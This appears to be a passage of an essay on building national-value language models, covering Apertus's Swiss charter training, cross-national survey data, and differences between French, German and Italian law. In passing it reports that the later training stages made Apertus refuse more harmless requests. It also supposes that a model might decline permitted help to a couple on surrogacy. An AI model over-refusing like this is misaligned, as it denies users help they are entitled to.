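| General preference training | 56.8 | 64.6 | 72.2 | 69.8 |
| Charter training | 66.7 | 64.6 | – | – |

In the new charter stage, the judge, now the newer Qwen3.6-27B, writes advice instead of giving a number. After the model answers a question, the judge reads the answer and the charter and explains how the answer could follow the charter more closely. The developers add this advice to the question and calculate the probability the model now assigns to each token of its original answer. They then train the model to assign similar probabilities without the advice, which makes wording that conflicts with the advice less likely.

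This stage took two hours on 128 chips, about a thousandth of the chip-hours that the German team needed to pretrain Soofi S. It raised the 8B model's charter score by 9.9 points and left its SwitzerlandQA score unchanged. A model can therefore learn to follow a national charter more closely without learning more about the country.

But the stage before the charter stage raised the charter score by 22.5 points, although its judge scored answers only for helpfulness. We would expect this if most of the charter describes a good assistant. The charter stage also added 10 points on AlpacaEval, a general test of chat quality. Some of the improvement under the charter may therefore have little to do with Swiss values.

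The choice of training questions supports the same conclusion. The developers used 8,354 safety prompts because these raised the charter score more than the alternatives, which included a set of conversations about values. Safety prompts mostly involve the charter's article on preventing harm, which is among the least distinctively Swiss. Xu and colleagues also report that the later stages made both models much more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

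#### When values compete with ability

The developers twice gave up some charter training to protect the model's maths ability. In one case, they tried having Apertus criticise its own answers, which would have removed the need for Qwen, the Chinese model acting as judge. The charter score reached 73.2%, compared with 67.4% when Qwen gave the criticism, but maths results fell by roughly 3%, so they kept Qwen.

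They also left the charter stage out of the 70B model, because it seemed to harm maths performance there too. After the release, they traced the harm to inconsistent settings between two training runs. With the settings corrected, the stage raised the 70B model's charter score by only 2.4%.

The default system prompt also no longer gives the 70B model the charter. The prompt recommended for the first version included a summary of the charter and an instruction to "emphasize consensus-building and federalist principles". The version 1.5 default gives only the model's name, origin and basic abilities. The 70B model still has a higher charter score than the smaller model, even though only the smaller one went through the charter stage.

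Apertus's developers have published the 8B model from just before and just after the charter stage, so anyone can test whether the charter made it more Swiss. They could ask both versions whether local or national authorities should decide on headscarves, or whether a country should make a reform gradually or all at once. If the later version leaned further toward local decisions and gradual reform, across many wordings and in several languages, the charter stage would be the likely cause. Asking Qwen and Llama the same questions would show whether Apertus differs from them at all.

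Users seem to choose Apertus mostly for reasons other than its values. CSCS (2026) reports that the canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive documents without relying on a commercial provider, and that a news site in Basel chose it for its openness. According to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, a member of the project knows of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred derived versions. Developers in Singapore, for example, adapted the model to Southeast Asian languages. Further training of this kind could weaken whatever effect the charter had.

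### China's legal duty

The Chinese state decides which values a model should express and enforces them by law. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer such services to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". The Communist Party's official list has twelve, including patriotism, harmony, democracy, freedom and the rule of law. The measures also prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the state or harms national unity. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms, and regulators can order changes or suspend a service.

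Several words on the Chinese list would fit into a European charter, but the two differ in who interprets the words and what happens to a company that disagrees. The Apertus developers wrote their own charter, and no law obliges other Swiss companies to follow it. The developers were also free to drop the charter stage when it seemed to harm their larger model. A company serving the public in China can't set aside its duty, even to improve its model's maths results.

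For Apertus, a Qwen model judged answers against the Swiss charter. Alibaba must follow China's rules when it offers Qwen to the public there, so training meant to satisfy Chinese regulators may have influenced the model that did the judging, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

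## How far apart are French, German and Italian values?

Most of the Swiss charter would suit any democracy. A French or Italian charter could be much the same unless people in France or Italy want something that people elsewhere don't. Large surveys, the best evidence on this, show real differences between France, Germany and Italy but no single pattern. On some questions, Germans are closer to Americans than to Italians.

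### The cultural map

The best-known picture of national values is the Inglehart–Welzel map, which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. Each country is a point on two axes. The vertical axis runs from traditional values at the bottom to secular-rational values at the top and, according to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), measures how important religious doctrine is in a society. The horizontal axis runs from survival values on the left to self-expression values on the right, and measures how freely people plan their lives, independently of family obligations.

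*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) describes how researchers calculate the positions. They start with ten indicators: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, personal autonomy and post-materialism (roughly, caring more about free speech and having a say than about order and stable prices). Principal component analysis, the technique that Buyl and colleagues applied to models, reduces each person's answers to two scores. A country's position is the weighted average of its residents' scores. The two scores capture 39% of the variation in the answers, so the map omits most of the differences between people's answers.

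The 2020 version of the map, available from the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, groups Germany with Protestant Europe, France and Italy with Catholic Europe, and the United States with the English-speaking countries. These labels refer to religious and linguistic history, so a largely secular France still counts as Catholic. The four countries are close together when compared with the rest of the world. The version in *Cultures as networks of cultural traits* (2020) places most of Catholic and Protestant Europe in the same quarter of the map as the United States, and many African, Asian and Muslim-majority countries outside it.

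### Eight questions in four countries

Answers to single survey questions are more useful than map positions for deciding how a model should answer. The percentages below come from interviews the two survey projects conducted in 2017 and 2018. King's College London published them in four 2023 reports: *A growing liberalisation*, *Belief, faith and religion*, *Parenting priorities* and *UK attitudes to immigration*.

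| Share of people who … | France | Germany | Italy | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| say God is important in their life | 23 | 29 | 45 | 57 |
| consider homosexuality justifiable | 48 | 67 | 35 | 44 |
| consider abortion justifiable | 49 | 29 | 23 | 24 |
| consider euthanasia justifiable | 49 | 55 | 33 | 30 |
| trust people of another religion | 63 | 58 | 51 | 75 |
| want children to learn obedience | 26 | 12 | 23 | 21 |
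| want employers to put nationals before immigrants when jobs are scarce | 43 | 27 | 66 | 45 |
| think immigrants have been good for the country's development | 27 | 27 | 25 | 40 |

For the first four questions, people chose a number from 1 to 10, and the percentages count answers from 8 to 10. For obedience, people could pick up to five of eleven qualities that children should learn at home.

No country is the most liberal on every question. Germans are the most accepting of homosexuality and euthanasia, but the French are far more likely to find abortion justifiable. Italians and Americans are within three points of each other on abortion, euthanasia and obedience. All three European countries differ most clearly from the United States on the importance of God, trust in people of other religions and the effect of immigrants. Americans gave the more favourable answers on the last two, which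 is probably not what most people have in mind when they want a model with European rather than American values.

France and Germany differ most on how to bring up children. In Germany, 70% of people consider independence an especially important quality in children, compared with 56% in the United States, 41% in Italy and 36% in France. Americans chose hard work far more often (68%) than the French (41%), Germans (40%) or Italians (29%). A model that gives parenting advice might therefore have more room for a national stance than one that answers questions about democracy.

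The Institute for Futures Studies also combines questions about personal freedom, tolerance and equality into an index from 0 to 100. Germany scores 68, the United States 62 and Italy 56, so Americans again fall between two European publics.

These opinions can change quickly. The share of Germans who considered euthanasia justifiable rose from 26% in 2008 to 57% in 2017, a larger change than any gap between the four countries on that question. Over roughly the decade before the latest interviews, the share of people who wanted employers to favour nationals fell from 49% to 27% in Germany and rose from 39% to 43% in France, reversing the order of the two countries. Relative positions can evidently shift on individual questions, even though the World Values Survey describes countries' relative positions on its map as astonishingly stable. A developer who gave a model the German stance on euthanasia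 in 2008 would have had to reverse it within ten years.

Newer data are coming. The eighth wave of the World Values Survey covers 2024 to 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*. The European Values Study's *Survey 2026* describes a wave that also examines "European values" in the sense of the EU treaties, which could help clarify what the sponsors of European models mean by the term.

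### What a newer survey adds

Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, phoned about 1,000 adults in each of France, Germany and Italy between January and April 2025. It asked them whether various things were morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. The table shows the percentage who answered "morally unacceptable", from Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2026).

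| | France | Germany | Italy | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married people having an affair | 53 | 55 | 67 | 90 |
| Homosexuality | 12 | 5 | 12 | 39 |
| Abortion | 11 | 15 | 28 | 47 |
| Gambling | 32 | 32 | 71 | 29 |
| Using contraceptives | 2 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The gap between Americans and Europeans looks much wider here. Americans condemn affairs, homosexuality and abortion far more often than the French, Germans or Italians do. France and Germany are nearly identical, and Italy differs from them mainly on gambling.

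The gaps between countries also differ between the two surveys. In the older interviews, the French were 20 points more likely than Germans to find abortion justifiable, but in Pew's survey only 4 points separate the shares who find it unacceptable. Both results could be right, because many Germans may think abortion is justified in some circumstances, choose a number in the middle of the 10-point scale, and still not call it unacceptable. Italians were less likely than the French to rate homosexuality as justifiable in 2018, but in 2025 the same share of each called it unacceptable. That may reflect seven years of changing opinion, the option of saying it isn't a moral issue, or both.

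### A measure of cultural distance

In 2020, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues proposed a single number for the cultural distance between two countries, which makes such comparisons easier. They adapted it from the fixation index, which geneticists use to measure how much of the genetic variation in a set of populations lies between the populations rather than within them. Muthukrishna's team treated answers to the World Values Survey as if they were variants of a gene.

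For a yes-or-no question and two countries with equal weight, the index is:

distance = ((p₁ − p₂) ÷ 2)² ÷ (m × (1 − m))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who say yes in each country, and m is the average of the two shares. The distance is 0 if the shares are equal, and 1 if everybody in one country says yes and nobody in the other does. On priority for nationals in hiring, the German share is 0.27 and the Italian share 0.66, so the distance is 0.195² ÷ (0.465 × 0.535), or about 0.15. This means nationality accounts for about 15% of the variation in Germans' and Italians' answers to that question.

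Applying the formula to each question in the two tables and averaging the results gives these distances:

| Pair of countries | Eight questions, 2017–18 | Five moral questions, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| France and Germany | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| France and Italy | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| Germany and Italy | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| France and US | 3.3% | 8.8% |
| Germany and US | 3.8% | 9.2% |
| Italy and US | 2.0% | 7.9% |

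On the eight older questions, Germany is farther from Italy than from the United States, and Italians are about as close to Americans as the French are to Germans. On Pew's five questions, each European country is closer to the other two than to the United States. The contrast comes mostly from the choice of questions. Pew's list includes extramarital affairs, on which Americans are unusually strict, and leaves out immigration and the upbringing of children, on which Europeans disagree with one another. The list is also so short that removing the gambling question alone would reduce Italy's distance from both France and Germany to less than 2%.

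These figures are rough because they reduce graded answers to yes or no and cover only a few subjects. But any longer questionnaire would also reflect somebody's view of which subjects matter. A developer's claim that a model is closer to French values than to American ones could therefore be true for one reasonable list of questions and false for another.

### People and averages

All the distances in the table are below 10%, so over 90% of the variation is between people in the same country. Suppose the average answer to a question, on a scale from 1 to 10, is 6.0 in one country and 6.5 in another, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average, is 2.5 in both. If the answers follow a bell curve, the two countries' distributions overlap by 92%. A random person from the country with the higher average would give a higher answer than a random person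 from the other about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the distributions were identical.

Nationality then explains about 1% of the variance. Each country's average is 0.25 from the midpoint between the two averages, so the variance between countries is 0.25², or 0.0625. The variance within each country is 2.5², or 6.25, so the variance between countries is about 1% of the total.

A survey could still detect the difference with near certainty. With 1,000 people in each country, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.1 between the averages, while the actual gap is 0.5. Averaging cancels most of the differences between individuals but keeps the difference between countries. Researchers will therefore conclude that nationality hardly matters if they test how well it predicts a person's answer, but may find a clear and lasting difference in the same data if they compare national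 averages.

A national model answers individuals, so the small percentage matters more than the clear difference between averages. Suppose a model always answers 6.0 in the country where the average is 6.5. Its average squared distance from residents' answers is 6.5. Answering with the national average instead would reduce this by less than 4%, to 6.25. The improvement would be larger on questions like the German and Italian one about jobs, but the tables contain few of them.

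### Are nations the right unit?

Researchers who study values disagree about whether to compare nations at all, a dispute Wightman and colleagues summarise. Fischer and Schwartz argued in 2011 that values vary much more within countries than between them. Greenfield attributed this in 2014 to people adapting their values to local conditions, which differ widely within a country. Akaliyski and colleagues replied in 2021 that nations are powerful cultural units around which people organise their values. They consider nationality a stronger influence than demographic differences within a country or a religion shared across the world.

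The overlap example shows how both sides can have good evidence, but not whether nationality matters more than religion. Pew's abortion figures allow a small test of that question because they separate Christians from people with no religion.

In France, 13% of Christians and 6% of people with no religion call abortion morally unacceptable. The figures are 18% and 11% in Germany, 34% and 9% in Italy, and 59% and 23% in the United States. French Christians are much closer to non-religious French people than to Christians in Italy or the United States, as Akaliyski and colleagues would expect. But non-religious Italians are much closer to the French than to Italian Christians. American Christians and non-religious Americans are 36 points apart, the same gap as between the United States and France.

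National differences also depend partly on how many people belong to each group. Christians made up about 70% of Pew's Italian sample and just under half of its French one. If Italy had France's mix of Christians and non-religious people, and each Italian group kept its opinions, the gap between the two countries on abortion would shrink by a little under a third. The rest of the gap exists mostly because Italian Christians disapprove of abortion more often than French Christians do. Being Christian apparently makes more difference to views of abortion in Italy than in France. According to Wightman and colleagues, Miles and Yeh (2022) also found that the effects of demographic characteristics on values vary considerably between countries. Vilar and colleagues (2020), however, found that culture hardly changes the effects of age and gender.

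Developers of a national model can't rely on religion or nationality alone. If they considered only religion, they would overlook the difference between French and Italian Christians. A model trained on the average Italian opinion would have a view of abortion that is too strict for most non-religious Italians and too permissive for many practising Catholics.

### Does the same question mean the same thing?

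All these comparisons assume that people in different countries understood the questions the same way. The European Values Study tries to ensure this. According to GESIS, a German institute that archives social surveys, the 2017 questionnaire started from an English master version. Each national team had it translated into every language that at least 5% of the population speaks, and a central team monitored the work.

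Careful translation can't remove every difference in meaning. In surveys, 45% of the French consider unselfishness an especially important quality in children, compared with 31% of Italians and only 6% of Germans. King's College London found that the German figure had stayed below 10% since 1990, so the low result isn't limited to one survey. A gap this large suggests a problem with the wording, though Germans may also care less about unselfishness than the French. The obvious German translation, *Selbstlosigkeit*, is closer to self-denial than to sharing, and few parents would want to teach children to have no regard for themselves. Germans also often chose independence, which may have left less room for unselfishness because people could pick only five qualities.

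Even a word that is easy to translate can have different associations in different countries. 75% of Italians called themselves religious, compared with 58% of Americans. But Americans were more likely to say that God was important in their lives, and 69% of them believed in hell, compared with 39% of Italians (all figures from King's College London). For some Italians, "religious" may mean having grown up in a Catholic family and married in church, while for an American it may imply active belief. A test that compared a model with Italians on only one of these questions could make Italy look more or less religious than the United States, depending on the question.

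Survey answers about trust are similarly hard to interpret, even within one language. According to Our World in Data (2024), only about 26% of people in France and Italy agree that "most people can be trusted", compared with over 60% in the Nordic countries. The other option is that one needs to be "very careful in dealing with people". Yet 63% of the French say they trust people of another religion. It is more likely that many French people see being careful with strangers as compatible with trusting them than that they distrust people in general but not people of other faiths.

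Statisticians check for such problems by testing whether a set of questions has the same structure in each country, a property they call measurement invariance. At the first level, configural invariance, the same questions group together in every country, so people who score high on one question about tradition tend to score high on the others. At the second, metric invariance, a one-point difference in an answer reflects the same difference in the underlying value in every country. Comparing national averages strictly requires a third level, scalar invariance, at which people who hold a value equally strongly choose the same number, whatever their country. If Italians were more willing than Germans to choose high numbers regardless of the question, scalar invariance would fail, and Italians would appear to hold every value more strongly.

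France, Germany, Italy and the United States are among the easier countries to compare. Wightman and colleagues cite a 2016 warning by Alemán and Woods that the World Values Survey's broad value dimensions lack configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies, a group that includes all four countries. They also cite studies that found metric invariance for the European Social Survey's short questionnaire on Schwartz's basic values. Metric invariance supports comparing how values relate to one another in each country, but not necessarily comparing the countries' averages.

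The way a survey reaches people can affect their answers as much as its language does. Pew's American participants answered mainly online, where nobody hears the answer, while Europeans spoke to an interviewer. The American questionnaire also used "morally wrong" instead of "morally unacceptable". These differences could explain some of the transatlantic gap, though they are unlikely to account for a 36-point gap on abortion.

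Germany took part in both the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, according to the World Values Survey's *WVS/EVS Joint 2017 file*, so the two surveys can be compared using the same language and population. In the combined data, King's College London noticed that the share of Germans who considered abortion justifiable fell between 2017 and 2018. It seems unlikely that many Germans changed their minds within a year. A difference between the surveys, such as in their samples or question order, could have produced the decline.

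International surveys may also miss some of the subjects on which French, German or Italian views are most distinctive, and better translation can't fix this. To compare dozens of countries, researchers need questions that make sense in all of them, so they ask about God, abortion and obedience in children. Whether a pupil may wear a headscarf in a state school is a central question in France, but it would need a lot of explanation in a country with no such dispute. The three countries have written their positions on several such subjects into law.

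## On which questions do French, German and Italian law commit to different answers?

The law can give a definite answer even when opinion is divided. French deputies passed an assisted dying law in July 2026 by only 291 votes to 241, Robillard reports, but the country now has one set of rules. Statutes and court rulings also come with published reasons, which give a developer more material than survey percentages do.

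A country's law can change the information in a model's answer, such as a deadline or a penalty. It can also change the recommendation or the framing, meaning which consideration comes first and which side must justify itself. The differences are easiest to see on questions users might really ask.

### Religion in state schools

*A teacher at a state school wants to wear a headscarf in class. Should the head allow it?*

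In France the school head has no choice. Public employees may not display their religion at work. The rule for pupils is less strict, since a 2004 law bans only conspicuous signs and so permits a small cross on a necklace. A 1905 law keeps religious emblems off public buildings, including schools. Alsace and Moselle, which belonged to Germany in 1905, are an exception, and their state schools still teach religion.

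State neutrality in Germany leaves room for individuals to express their religion in school but limits what the state itself may display. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2015 that a state could ban teachers' headscarves only if they posed a sufficiently concrete danger to peace in the school or to the state's neutrality, not merely because they might cause trouble. Pupils may generally wear headscarves too, and the constitution makes religious instruction an ordinary subject in most state schools. But the same court ruled in 1995 that Bavaria could not require a cross in every classroom, because pupils have to attend school and cannot avoid seeing it.

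Italy has no law against teachers or pupils wearing headscarves. Its best-known dispute over religious symbols in schools concerns the crucifix, which royal decrees from the 1920s list among classroom furnishings. In 2021 Italy's highest ordinary court, the Corte di cassazione, held that these decrees no longer oblige schools to display it. A class may decide to have one, but the school must look for a solution that also respects those who object, for instance by adding symbols of other faiths.

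A French model might begin its answer about the teacher with the pupils' right to a neutral school, while a German one might begin with her freedom of religion and ask the head for evidence of a problem. An Italian model could leave the matter for the school community to work out. The models would also make different recommendations in cases that the law doesn't clearly settle, such as that of a mother who wears a headscarf while helping on a French school trip. She is neither a pupil nor a public employee, so a model has to decide whether she is more like a teacher or a visitor, and the French disagree about this.

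### Abortion

*I'm nine weeks pregnant and don't want to have a child. What should I do?*

A woman can usually end a pregnancy at this stage in France, Germany or Italy, but the three countries' laws describe abortion very differently.

In March 2024, France became the first country to write abortion into its constitution as a guaranteed freedom. The amendment leaves the conditions to ordinary law, which permits abortion on request up to 14 weeks of pregnancy and imposes no waiting period.

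In Germany, an abortion on request is unlawful, but it goes unpunished if the woman has counselling at least three days beforehand and a doctor performs the abortion within 12 weeks of conception. This rule goes back to a 1993 ruling by the Federal Constitutional Court, which held that the unborn have human dignity and a right to life, so the law must express disapproval of abortion even if it does not punish it. Abortion is lawful, under different rules, after rape or when the woman's health is in serious danger. A cross-party bill to make early abortion generally lawful lapsed when the parliament's term ended in 2025.

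Italy's Law 194 of 1978 combines both concerns in its first article, which guarantees "conscious and responsible procreation" and protects human life from its beginning. It permits abortion in the first 90 days if continuing the pregnancy would seriously endanger the woman's physical or mental health, taking her economic and family situation into account. In practice, the woman's own account of her situation is usually enough. She normally has to wait seven days after seeing a doctor. Health workers may refuse to take part on grounds of conscience unless her life is in danger. Roughly six in ten Italian gynaecologists refuse.

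A good answer therefore contains very different information in each country. A woman in Germany needs the address of a recognised counselling centre. A woman in Italy may most need to know which nearby hospital has doctors who perform abortions, so a model would need more than the text of Law 194 to answer her well.

The models could also frame their answers about abortion differently. German law requires counselling to encourage the woman to continue the pregnancy but leave the decision to her. A model that followed this rule would mention the financial and practical help available to parents before explaining how to arrange an abortion. In France, it has been an offence since 2017 to deter women from abortion by deliberately misleading them online. An honest answer that followed the German rule would not break the French law, but a French developer would have little reason to want it.

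None of these laws dictates whether a woman should have an abortion, so a model can have strong national commitments without recommending anything to her. Asking the model whether abortion on request is a wrong that the state should tolerate would be a clearer test of its stance. German law comes close to that view, while the French constitution treats abortion as a freedom.

### Assisted dying

*Should a person who isn't ill be able to get help to end their life?*

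All three countries have loosened their rules on assisted dying since 2019, but to different extents. The table compares the French law with the German and Italian rulings.

| | France, law of 2026 | Germany, ruling of 2020 | Italy, ruling of 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness | Incurable and life-threatening, in an advanced or terminal phase | Not required | Irreversible |
| Suffering | Resistant to treatment, or unbearable to a patient who declines treatment; psychological suffering alone is not enough | Not required | Physical or psychological, and intolerable to the patient |
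| Dependence on life support | Not required | Not required | Required |
| May someone else administer the substance? | A doctor or nurse may, if the patient physically cannot | No | No |

German law is the most permissive about who may receive help to die. In 2015 parliament made it a crime to offer assisted suicide as a regular service, but left help in isolated cases unpunished. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down this ban, as its *Criminalisation of assisted suicide services unconstitutional* (2020) explains. It derived a right to a self-determined death from personal autonomy and human dignity. The right applies at every stage of life, and people do not have to justify their decision by illness, religion or what others consider reasonable, because a state that accepted only certain motives would be judging whose reasons for dying were good enough.

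But the court also accepted that the state should protect people from pressure and ensure that they decide freely. It worried that assisted suicide could come to seem normal for the old and ill, who might then feel obliged to use it to avoid being a burden. Parliament may therefore regulate assisted suicide, provided that people can still get help in practice. Nobody has to provide that help, according to the headnotes of the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 26 February 2020* (2020).

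More than six years later, Germany still had no such regulation. The press commentary *Kommentar zur fehlenden gesetzlichen Regulierung des assistierten Suizids* (Mittelstand Cafe, 30 October 2026) complains that associations set their own standards for assisting suicide, while even opening a snack bar in Germany requires lengthy official checks.

Italian judges started from almost the opposite principle. In a 2018 order, the Constitutional Court wrote that the right to life obliges the state to protect life and does not give people a right to be helped to die. It made an exception because Italian patients may already refuse life support and die as a result. For a patient in that position, the judges thought, a complete ban on help served no sufficient purpose and could force them to die more slowly. Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza 242/2019* (2019), which decided the same case, therefore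 exempts helpers from punishment only if the patient depends on life support, meets the other conditions in the table and can decide freely. The court also required a public health body to check the conditions after an ethics committee gives its opinion.

France created a right to medical aid in dying. Under the final text, the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative au droit à l’aide à mourir* (2026), the patient must be an adult and either a French citizen or a settled resident. A doctor consults at least one specialist and one other health worker, then decides within 15 days of the formal request. The patient must then wait at least two days before confirming the request. Doctors and nurses may refuse to take part but must name willing colleagues. Public health insurance covers the cost.

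The prime minister asked the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, to examine whether such a short reflection period respected personal liberty and dignity, according to the government website info.gouv.fr. The Council upheld the law on 14 August 2026 with three reservations (AP-HP, *Décision n° 2026-910 DC du 14 août 2026*, 2026). One lets private institutions refuse to host the procedure if their mission is clearly incompatible with it and patients can go elsewhere. The law took effect on 20 August, but nobody can use it until the government issues decrees (AP-HP, *Loi n° 2026-794 du 18 août 2026*, 2026). *Lois sur la fin de vie* (Lombard, 2026) gives 2027 as the expected date.

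On the question about a person who isn't ill, French and Italian law lead to no, while German law leads to a conditional yes. A German model might ask whether the decision is free, a French one whether medicine can still relieve the suffering, and an Italian one whether the patient could already die by refusing treatment. These approaches apply to questions about policy. If users seem to be asking about themselves, a model's first task in all three countries is to get them support, and nothing in the German ruling prevents that.

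### The hijacked airliner

*Hijackers are flying an airliner with 160 passengers toward a stadium with 50,000 people in it. Should the air force shoot it down?*

A German law of January 2005 allowed the armed forces, as a last resort, to shoot down an aircraft being used as a weapon. Two years earlier, an armed man had circled over Frankfurt's banking district in a stolen light aircraft and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank. Four lawyers, a patent attorney and an airline captain challenged the law, arguing that they flew often and that it allowed the state to kill them.

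The judges agreed. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006), the passengers on such a plane have no control over what happens to them, and a state that kills them to save others treats them as mere objects. This violates their dignity, the value every human being has for their own sake. The court then considered several replies:

- **The passengers will die within minutes anyway.** The court answered that life and dignity have the same protection however long a person has left. It added that officials on the ground can rarely be sure what is happening on board. The man over Frankfurt, for example, landed safely.
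- **People who board a plane accept the risk.** The court called the idea that they consent to the state shooting them down an "entirely preposterous fiction".
- **The state must protect the people in the stadium.** It must, but only by means that the constitution allows.

The result changes if only the attackers are on board. They chose to attack and can stop at any time, so shooting them down treats them as people responsible for their actions. The court still struck down the whole provision, because the constitution did not allow the federal government to use military weapons in such an emergency.

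A model with this commitment would answer that the state may not authorise the shot, whatever the size of the crowd. Researchers could easily test this by changing the number of people in the stadium from 500 to 50,000. A model that answered no at 500 and yes at 50,000 would be weighing lives against one another, which the ruling forbids in this situation. In France the prime minister can order the air force to fire on a dangerous aircraft, and no comparable ruling of the Constitutional Council prevents this, so a French model might reasonably treat the numbers as relevant.

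A model that never took the number of lives into account would be misapplying the German principle. Suppose a rescue boat can reach either one swimmer or five. The crew can save the five without killing anyone or using the sixth person as a means, so the airliner ruling does not require them to ignore the numbers. The court left open whether a minister who gave the order anyway would deserve punishment, and whether different rules apply to an attack meant to destroy the state itself.

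Under Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, if a car cannot avoid endangering human life, its software may not weight people differently by personal characteristics such as age. The forced-choice experiments that calculate exchange rates between lives in different countries prompt a model to do something quite similar to what this law prohibits for cars.

The ruling also shows why including the word "dignity" in a charter would give a model very little guidance. German judges have used it to protect passengers from the state, to recognise a right to end one's own life and to declare abortion unlawful. Opponents of the French law on assisted dying argued that it violated dignity, and the Constitutional Council replied that the law's rules on consent respected dignity. Training a model on the reasoning in these rulings would give the word a more definite meaning, which would differ between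 countries.

### Surrogacy

*We live in Milan, and an agency in California has offered to find us a surrogate mother. What should we know?*

All three countries prohibit surrogacy at home, though they punish different people. France treats surrogacy contracts as void and punishes intermediaries. Germany punishes doctors and agencies but exempts the surrogate and the intended parents.

The three countries differ on whether to punish citizens for using surrogacy abroad. Since December 2024, Italy has applied its surrogacy ban to Italian citizens who use it abroad, even where it is legal. They risk up to two years in prison and a fine of between €600,000 and €1 million. French and German couples do not face such a penalty for a lawful surrogacy in California, but they may have to go to court for both partners to be recognised as parents.

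Information matters most here, because a model that gave the couple in Milan the French answer could expose them to prosecution. The model should also ask whether they are Italian citizens, since the 2024 extension doesn't cover every resident of Italy.

Framing matters if the couple ask for help comparing surrogacy agencies. Italy's Constitutional Court wrote in 2017 that surrogacy intolerably offends women's dignity. A model that shared this view might decline to help even a Spanish couple to whom Italian law does not apply, whereas one that only knew Italian law would warn the Italians and help the Spaniards.

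### Counting people by ethnic origin

*How can our company find out whether it discriminates against Black applicants?*

French law usually prohibits a company from recording each applicant's race and comparing hiring rates, an approach an American adviser would probably suggest. The constitution guarantees equality without distinction of origin, race or religion, and in 2007 the Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity could not rest on ethnic origin or race. Researchers may use objective facts such as birthplace or former nationality. France's national statistics institute asks about parents' birthplace, and companies can send matched fictitious applications under French-sounding and African-sounding names.

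Germany doesn't record race in its official statistics either, but it has long counted people with a family history of immigration. Italy mostly counts by citizenship and country of birth. But in the province of South Tyrol, it divides public jobs among Italian, German and Ladin speakers in proportion to their numbers, and applicants have to show which group they belong to. French constitutional law would hardly allow such a system.

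The French position rests on a view of how the state should relate to its citizens. Its defenders think that official racial categories strengthen the divisions they measure, while critics reply that a country cannot fight discrimination without measuring it. A French model could describe only the methods that French law allows. If it also held a French commitment, it would be less likely to recommend racial categories even to a country with no law on the matter.

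### Where the three agree against the United States

The three countries share some of their clearest legal commitments. Holocaust denial has been a crime in France since 1990. Germany punishes denial that is likely to disturb public peace, and Italy treats denial as an aggravating factor in incitement to racial hatred. In the United States, the First Amendment generally protects Holocaust denial from punishment.

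These laws matter for a question such as "Should people go to prison for denying the Holocaust?" A model with the European commitment would defend punishment as a protection for victims and democracy, while an American one might begin with the danger of letting governments decide which claims people may make. The laws hardly affect what a model should say about history, because a good American model also states that the Holocaust happened.

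The laws can also apply to what models write. In November 2025, Paris prosecutors extended an investigation of the platform X to include French-language posts in which Grok repeated a Holocaust deniers' claim about the gas chambers at Auschwitz.

The death penalty is a simpler example. The French, German and Italian constitutions all prohibit it, while the US federal government and many states retain it. On both subjects, a developer who wanted a model to differ from American law would need European commitments rather than French, German or Italian ones.

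### How much European law leaves to each country

The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union is one of two documents that set common limits on French, German and Italian law. It begins with human dignity and prohibits the death penalty, but it binds member states only when they apply EU law, so it mostly does not cover school dress or abortion.

The European Convention on Human Rights covers 46 countries, and people can take their own government to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. On moral and religious questions where European countries disagree, the judges usually leave each state some room to decide, which they call its margin of appreciation.

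In the best-known example, *Lautsi v. Italy*, a mother objected to the crucifixes in her sons' classrooms. Seven judges unanimously found in 2009 that Italy had violated the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2011 a larger panel reversed this by 15 votes to 2. It called a crucifix on a wall an essentially passive symbol that does not influence pupils as teaching does, and noted that Italian schools were open to other religions.

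In *S.A.S. v. France* (2014), a Muslim woman challenged France's ban on covering the face in public. The judges rejected the government's arguments that the ban protected human dignity and equality between men and women. But they called the ban a choice of society and accepted, again by 15 votes to 2, that France could use it to protect "living together", the idea that people in a shared space should be open to contact with one another.

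The same court let Italy keep a religious symbol in its schools and France ban a religious garment from its streets, without declaring either policy right. A model that followed only the Convention would have to accept both policies, so a promise to respect European values leaves open most questions on which the three countries differ.

European human rights law limits how far national laws can differ. In *Mennesson v. France* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights let France prohibit surrogacy, but not refuse to recognise the legal tie between children born to a surrogate in California and their biological father. A national model could therefore defend the French ban, but if it recommended leaving such children without a legal father, it would be recommending something European law does not allow.

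### Can a model state a law without sharing its values?

One could object that none of this requires a national model, because a foreign model with current legal texts can report the law of all three countries.

The objection is right about information and about much advice. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz pointed out that people can speak from a point of view they do not hold. A meat-eater can tell a vegetarian friend, "You shouldn't eat that, there's bacon in it", without thinking that eating bacon is wrong. Similarly, a lawyer who opposes assisted dying can tell a client what French law allows and work out how it applies to an unusual case.

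People regularly distinguish what the law is from whether they agree with it. The Université Catholique de Lille (2026), for example, acknowledged the Constitutional Council's decision on assisted dying while maintaining that the law violates the dignity of the person. A model could likewise state any country's law correctly and reject it, or state the law and express no view.

It also wouldn't make sense for a model to endorse whatever the law currently requires. A French model that did so would have opposed assisted dying until the summer of 2026 and then supported it, without any new argument. A German model would have accepted assisted-suicide services until 2015, condemned them until 2020 and then accepted them again. These changes would reflect a commitment to obeying the law, which an American model with an up-to-date legal database could also have.

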